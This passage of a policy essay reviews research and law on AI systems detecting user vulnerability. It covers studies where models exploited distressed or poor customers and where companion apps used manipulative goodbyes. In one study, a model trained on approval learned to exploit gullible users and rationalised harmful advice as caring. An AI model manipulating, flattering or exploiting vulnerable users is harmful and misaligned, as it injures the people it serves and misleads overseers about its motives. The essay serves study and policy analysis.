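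Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions. They recorded which option a model preferred, then instructed it to promote the other one. Each vulnerable customer had a counterpart whose message differed by one sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." For each customer, they measured how much more often the model used the customer's situation as leverage when given the instruction. They then subtracted the counterpart's increase from the vulnerable customer's. A positive result means that the model targeted the vulnerability rather than just selling harder to everyone.

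Twelve of the models targeted customers who were distressed or short of money. Among the nine open models, distress added an average of 6.7 percentage points and lack of money 10.4. The models usually told anxious customers that the choice would bring relief, and told poor ones that the cost was a saving or an investment. But having nobody to talk to made no difference, and customers who admitted knowing little were slightly safer than those who claimed to know a lot. The models therefore targeted the vulnerabilities that gave them a persuasive sales argument, rather than vulnerability in general.

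Two OpenAI models behaved differently. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the option the business preferred to any customer. GPT-5.4-mini did so in about a third of its replies when the instruction was explicit, but it was less likely to use a customer's situation as leverage if the customer was poor, and it once advised a customer short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

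All of these customers were synthetic, so the results show what assistants write but not whether people believe it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) gave real people AI advisers with hidden objectives. According to Jiang and colleagues, participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

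### Companion apps and goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps react when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 200 short conversations with each of six apps and said goodbye at the end of each conversation. Five of the apps replied manipulatively in a combined 374 of 1,000 conversations, ranging from 27 of 200 for Chai to 118 of 200 for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

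They then tried such replies on 1,161 American adults, who had chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion built for the experiment. After saying goodbye, participants could leave whenever they liked.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterward | Average seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Wants to say one more thing | 3.60 | 98 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
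| Protests that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Begs the user not to go | 0.93 | 42 |

People stayed because "one more thing" made them curious or because some of the other replies made them angry enough to write back, not because they were enjoying themselves. About three quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

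The companion that begs users to stay reverses the usual roles by presenting itself as the vulnerable one, telling users that it needs them and exists only for them. More than half of those who wrote back answered politely, as if leaving might hurt it. The tactic exploits people's readiness to respond to someone who seems vulnerable, although it kept users in the conversation for less time than any of the other tactics.

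In another experiment, with 1,137 people, those who read the "one more thing" reply were no more inclined to quit the app or complain about it than those who read a neutral reply. A company that tests its app for engagement and complaints would therefore have good reason to keep the tactic that works best.

This is solid evidence that the tactics hold people's attention, but weaker evidence about vulnerability. The apps reacted to a goodbye, which anyone might say, and nobody showed that the apps treated lonely users differently. The extra time users stayed was short, and the participants were paid volunteers. The audit also doesn't establish whether the companies wrote these replies, rewarded them in training, or used models that imitated clingy characters from fiction.

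### Vulnerable users in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used privacy-protecting software to analyze 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their own values.

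About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. A smaller share, 0.076 percent, had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, but at a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 daily. In the most common pattern, a user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution. Conversations with more vulnerable users had more potential for harm and were more likely to show signs that harm had occurred.

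This does not show that Claude singled out vulnerable people. Someone in a crisis is more likely to ask what to believe or do, and is therefore more likely to receive an answer that could mislead them. The ratings are also fairly rough. Another Claude model assigned most of them, and although Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of its ratings came within one level of a human's, the scale has only four levels.

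Their approval data matter more for the training experiments. Users who left feedback gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This is evidence that some real people reward replies that are bad for them, which Williams and colleagues had to assume. Such people may still not want flattery in the long run. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), one person who used a chatbot for emotional support said, "I kind of wish my chatbot would fight with me a little bit more."

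### Personal information and persuasion

If detecting people's weaknesses makes AI more manipulative, giving a model personal information should make it more persuasive, but the evidence is mixed. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people debate either a human or GPT-4. Some debaters, human or machine, received basic facts about their opponent. People who debated an informed GPT-4 had 81.7 percent higher odds of moving toward their opponent's view than people who debated another human. If half of those who debated a human had moved, about 65 percent of those who debated the informed GPT-4 would have. Without the personal facts, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

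The effect looks much smaller in Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Personalizing political arguments, whether by instruction or by training, added 0.43 percentage points to their effect on average and never more than one point. *Tailored to you* (2026) notes that model size, training method and rhetorical strategy all mattered more in that study. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalized for the wrong sort of person did worst in both studies, behind even the generic ones.

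These studies are reassuring about political advertising, but they offer less evidence about exploitation. Knowing a woman's age and politics is very different from knowing that she is about to lose her home. A swindler also doesn't need to persuade the average person. A technique that barely affects most people could still ruin a few, and the average effect would not reveal the harm to them.

Susceptibility may not be a stable trait that a model could look up. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's responses changed with the framing, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' advice to look for vulnerable situations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. How often a model tried to manipulate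 people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded, so counting manipulative sentences, as Jiang and colleagues did, is a poor guide to the damage.

### Whether detection has helped anyone

The strongest reason for AI systems to detect vulnerability is that some users are thinking about suicide. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been obvious.

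*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to tell users where to get help. In a test described in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers in trouble. General chatbots gave no referral in about a quarter of conversations, and companion bots did worse on every measure, including recognizing when a user needed professional help.

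Models seem to do worse in longer conversations. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote 718 conversations for *DistressBench* (2026), and models scored 74.2 percent on those with a single message and 68.5 percent on those with several. *K-Bench* (2026) likewise warns that recognizing one explicit crisis does not show that a model can respond safely in a realistic conversation. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) concluded that safe responses depend heavily on how developers train and protect a model, not just on its size.

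All of these tests measure what a chatbot writes. None tracked whether a referral led to a phone call, or whether a call kept anyone alive. There is some evidence that real users benefit, but with a milder problem: De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. That supports paying attention to what users say, though it doesn't isolate the effect of detecting vulnerability. For now, the case that detection saves people rests mostly on the reasonable assumption that someone in danger is better off with a helpline number than without one.

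### Reward as temptation

Training on approval resembles the temptation that Levinas described in 1984, because harmful replies get the most reward from the people least able to see through them. But this is a temptation to exploit rather than to kill, and it doesn't require the self-interest that Burggraeve saw behind the temptation to kill. Llama had no stake in the pharmacist's gambling. Her susceptibility mattered only because of the reward that Williams and colleagues had chosen.

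For Levinas, a defenseless person tempts me to harm her and also forbids me to do it. Training on approval reproduces only the temptation. The model learned to treat users well if they gave harmful advice low ratings. Gameable users rated such advice highly, so nothing they did protected them. In this kind of training, a user can restrain a model only by lowering its reward, whereas the ethical resistance Levinas described comes from someone who has no such power. Even when people in Zhang and colleagues' study explicitly asked for honesty, it made almost no difference.

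The prohibition therefore has to come from somewhere else. Llama's earlier safety training supplied one, but it wore away within a few rounds. It did leave a trace, in that the model was slower to learn to exploit people whose notes called them gullible than people who liked red. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. If so, a sign of vulnerability briefly held it back, until the reward for ignoring the sign outweighed that caution.

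GPT-5.4-mini is a more hopeful case because it treated a customer's poverty as a reason not to sell. GPT-6.1-sol also protected poor customers, but only because it hardly pushed anyone to buy. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safeguards within models are possible, which is right when models are only given instructions. But they did not reward these models for sales, and a safeguard that withstands an instruction might still fail under repeated training, as Llama's did.

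Relying on a model's stated concern for its users would also be unwise. When Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before each reply, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, but it shows that a model can talk about someone's welfare while encouraging them to do something ruinous.

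A prohibition in Levinas's sense is addressed to someone who understands it and could disobey. It is doubtful that a language model fits this description, but the people who choose its reward do. Like the gunner who fires at map coordinates, they will never meet the pharmacist and may wish her well. Unlike the gunner, they can first test the reward on simulated users to see what it would do to someone like her.

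## Laws and designs that allow detection for help and forbid exploitation

Training a model on approval does not teach it not to exploit vulnerable people, so some legislators have put that duty on the companies that build and sell these models. The European Union forbids AI systems to exploit certain vulnerabilities. California and China have focused on making companies notice and protect users in trouble. A company that operates in all three places has to identify vulnerable users without profiting from their vulnerability.

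### What the European Union prohibits

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The prohibition applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behavior, or is meant to, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has applied since February 2, 2025. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act. Its official text on EUR-Lex adds bans on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, but leaves Article 5(1)(b) unchanged. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, companies that break any of these prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

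The European Commission explained each condition in its February 2025 guidelines. The guidelines give many examples but are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission understands vulnerability broadly, as any cognitive, emotional or physical susceptibility that affects a person's decisions, provided it comes from the person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Its examples of exploitation include a toy that gives a child virtual praise for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a therapeutic chatbot that gets people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products. Another is an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are desperate for money. The lender who buys lists of people behind on their rent does much the same. Printing the interest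 rate in large type would not excuse him, because this prohibition does not require the influence to be hidden.

A system materially distorts someone's behavior only if it substantially influences what the person does. The company need not have intended this. The lender may therefore have a defense. Suppose a woman facing eviction understands his terms and would have looked for such a loan anyway. On most philosophers' definitions he exploits her by charging so much, but it is hard to argue that his advertisement distorted her behavior.

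Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators have to consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission says the prohibition does not cover a companion app whose humanlike design makes users more engaged but is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. The manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people for a minute or two, a delay that would hardly count as significant harm. A regulator would have to show that many such delays together lead to dependence.

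None of this prevents a company from detecting vulnerability in order to help. The Commission's examples of lawful systems include one that detects when a driver is tired and alerts him to rest. Banks may also consider a client's age or economic situation if they do so to protect and support vulnerable clients. A charity could therefore run the lender's program to find tenants who need advice.

### Grief, loneliness and gullibility

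The Commission excludes loneliness and "grievances" from Article 5(1)(b) because anyone may experience them. It does not mention grief, but the same reasoning would exclude it, since both rich and poor people lose those they love. Heartbreak and gullibility would also be excluded. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count because they are economic situations. If an app sold a widower ever more expensive conversations with an imitation of his wife, his grief would not qualify him for this protection, although his age or poverty might.

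The list covers the vulnerability of people whom society leaves especially exposed, but not the vulnerability that Butler argues everyone shares. The EU could probably lengthen the list without prohibiting much honest trade. One reason for a short list is that ordinary businesses also serve people in distress. A florist who advertises funeral wreaths, for example, makes money from grief. But the prohibition would not affect him even if the list included grief, because he doesn't do his customers significant harm.

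A neighboring provision, Article 5(1)(a), closes part of the gap by prohibiting harmful manipulative and deceptive techniques, whoever the victim is. The Commission applies it even to systems that learn manipulation from human feedback without anyone intending it, which closely resembles what happened in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. But a regulator must show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. A company can also answer that the manipulation was incidental and that it had taken suitable precautions. A lonely man who pays too much for a plainly labeled subscription might not be protected by either provision.

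### California's duty to respond

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline.

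To refer a suicidal user to a hotline, a chatbot must recognize what the user has said. CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, described the law as ordering companies to monitor conversations, though its text does not explicitly require this. Starting in July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made and how they detect suicidal thoughts, without including personal information. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

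The number of referrals is a poor measure of success because a chatbot that misses most crises will make few referrals, and its operator's report could make its users appear to be doing well. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, would have required regular outside audits, but the enacted law does not. The law's duty to respond also covers only suicide and self-harm, so it does not apply when a user is gambling away his savings.

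SB 243 also lacks a rule against using signs of distress to sell things or to keep people talking. According to BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025), an earlier version would have barred unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive use, but this ban was also removed before the bill became law.

California has since adopted such rules for children. Newsom signed a second law on September 10, 2026, and OpenAI supports it, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after, according to Lecher, receiving tips from ChatGPT. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), forbids operators to sell personal information from a child's chats or use it to target advertising at the child. Operators must also take reasonable measures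 to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027. The new law also deletes SB 243's protections for minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion has no separate start date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for new California laws. For the six months in between, neither set of protections would apply, although operators would still have to refer suicidal users of any age to a crisis service. The new law sets no new limits on what companies may do with signs of distress in adults.

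### China's rules on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published rules for human-like AI services on April 10, 2026, effective July 15 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the growing risks that prompted the rules.

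A draft that the Cyberspace Administration released for comment in December 2025 would have given companies a broad duty to notice vulnerability. They would have had to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and step in when they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user spoke of suicide, a human employee would have had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also have banned companies from exploiting vulnerability by making psychological control or addiction a design goal. Only the text adopted in April binds companies, however.

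Assessing dependence would detect gradual harms that California's law misses, and a human may handle a crisis better than software. But employees would then read some of the most private things a user writes. The rules also aim to safeguard national security, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Users who suspect the authorities might see their conversations may not mention their despair.

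### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

As Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says in the same report that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

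These allegations mostly concern ChatGPT's responses to people in danger and OpenAI's public statements. An investigation by 42 states looks more closely at how the company makes money. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the states' June 2026 subpoena demands records on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged and how it handles health data. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

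If courts hold companies liable for the crises they miss, companies will want to detect more distress and keep better records of it. That would help some users but also give the companies more information to exploit.

### Limiting a signal to one purpose

The simplest safeguard is to allow only one use for each signal. A flag for suicide risk could trigger a helpline number and nothing else. EU data protection law already has a general rule of this kind, which forbids a company that collects personal data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one. Such a rule stops a sales manager from asking for a list of everyone the safety team flagged.

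Hiding the flag that marks a user as vulnerable achieves little if the program that picks advertisements still reads the whole conversation, because it can infer the vulnerability from other clues. Williams and colleagues' model, for example, learned to single out susceptible users by their favorite color. The limit therefore has to cover the conversation as well as the flag.

California's law for children does cover it, because it restricts all personal information a company gathers through the chatbot. But it lets the company use this information as necessary to "provide or maintain" a service the child requested. A company might argue that it maintains its chatbot by training it to hold children's interest.

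An auditor could check what a company actually does by adapting the paired-customer method of Jiang and colleagues to compare the advertisements shown to distressed and undistressed users. California will require independent audits, but the first are not due before 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, probably including many makers of companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

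Penalties may matter sooner. Public prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that earned $5 by targeting an insecure child would lose money on average if it had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying a $5,000 penalty. Such penalties raise an exploiter's costs without making detection worse for anyone else.

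A strict limit also blocks some good uses. Researchers would need an exception to find out whether people who received a helpline number were safer a month later. An app that detected a user's despair over debt could not alert a debt adviser. The rule could let the app do so with the user's permission, but people in a crisis may not answer the request.

### Keeping distress away from advertisers

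In May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document about young people in Australia and New Zealand, some as young as 14. According to the newspaper, Facebook told advertisers in the document that it could work out from posts and photos when these users felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. It said an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that the data were anonymous, aggregated and never used to target advertisements.

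This contradicts Susser and colleagues' version. But even on Facebook's account, someone at the company had studied teenagers' moods for marketers. An advertiser can't pick out one unhappy girl from aggregated data, but he could still use it to time his campaign. If the figures showed that teenagers feel worst on Sunday evenings, he could advertise to all of them then.

In the same year, Facebook expanded software that searched posts for signs of suicidal thoughts so that its staff could send help. It left out the European Union, where privacy law made such scanning difficult. Privacy laws that would stop advertisers from learning about a teenager's insecurity can also make it harder to find and help someone who is suicidal.

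OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free and cheapest plans. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* sets out a policy of keeping advertisements away from sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. OpenAI does not show advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, or share conversations with advertisers. To follow this policy, it has to recognize when a conversation is about mental health, so it detects vulnerability in order to keep advertisers away.

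OpenAI's policy blocks the most obvious misuse, which is showing an advertisement beside a confession of despair. But if a user leaves personalization on, OpenAI may choose later advertisements partly on the basis of past chats and memory, and the policy does not specify whether this excludes sensitive chats or memories. A woman who writes about her panic attacks on Monday should see no advertisement then, but that conversation might still affect which advertisements she sees beside a recipe on Tuesday.

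OpenAI does not name money trouble among its sensitive topics, and it lets financial companies advertise if they meet its criteria. The EU's prohibition does cover poverty, but not loneliness. A tenant who tells ChatGPT that he is behind on his rent might therefore get more protection from European law than from OpenAI's policy, while a lonely tenant might get none from either.

The policy also deprives some people of help, because a bereavement charity cannot advertise next to a conversation about grief. The loss is small as long as ChatGPT can recommend such a charity in its replies, which the advertising restriction does not cover.

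A larger weakness is that OpenAI can change the policy at any time. When it announced the exclusion of sensitive topics, it described how the test would work and said it would "expand responsibly". It also has a strong reason to sell more advertising. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) cites internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

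### Keeping distress out of engagement targets

OpenAI also states that it does not optimize for time spent. A company that keeps this promise has no direct reason to reward a chatbot for holding on to lonely users. But Williams and colleagues rewarded their model for approval, not time, and it still learned to exploit people. A promise about time doesn't cover training on approval, one of the best-documented causes of the problem. To address that, a company would have to stop training on ratings from people in distress, or check how those ratings change the model's behavior. If it left these ratings out, it would learn less about which replies comfort people.

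California will limit children's use of companion chatbots to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. The limit works whatever the company's motives are. But a child with nobody else to talk to could reach it in the middle of a bad night, so it would be safer to let the chatbot keep offering a helpline after the conversation ends.

### Not storing the signal

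If a system's assessments expire, as Xu and colleagues propose, nobody can later sell, steal or inherit a list of distressed people. Expiry would not prevent exploitation within a single conversation, as happened with the airline assistant in Jiang and colleagues' study.

Keeping no record of conversations also makes it harder to notice slow harms and to establish afterward what went wrong. In California, once an operator has acted on a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. Families can then find out what a chatbot told their child, but the company also holds records of children in crisis.

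The two aims are compatible if the systems that run the conversation can't access this archive. California's law partly does this. It requires a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default for most children, except for information needed to keep them safe, and its limits on advertising and sale also apply to the preserved records. SB 243's annual reports are a simpler compromise, since they give the state the number of referrals but no names.

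### Telling the user

Some companies already tell people a little about how they use what they infer. ChatGPT, for example, lets users ask why they are seeing a particular advertisement. The European Commission treats it as legitimate persuasion when a company analyzes customers' emotions with their knowledge to give them better support, but as manipulation when a company secretly infers emotions to charge people more at a weak moment.

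Transparency does little to stop the lender, and a notice helps only readers calm enough to take it in. Someone in the middle of a panic attack is unlikely to study an explanation of how a company chooses its ads.

The downside is greatest when the company tells somebody else. For an imminent threat of self-harm, California's new law will let chatbot operators either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline, although Lecher reports that it will require them to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat. Operators may not notify a parent if this risks serious harm to the child, and if they do notify one, they must tell the child. They must also warn children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may hear about such conversations.

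Some teenagers who get that warning will hide their worst thoughts or move to an app with fewer safeguards. The helpline option reduces this problem, since a boy who is afraid of his father can still get help. Warning teenagers is still better than saying nothing, because one who learns only afterward that a chatbot reported him may never confide in one again.
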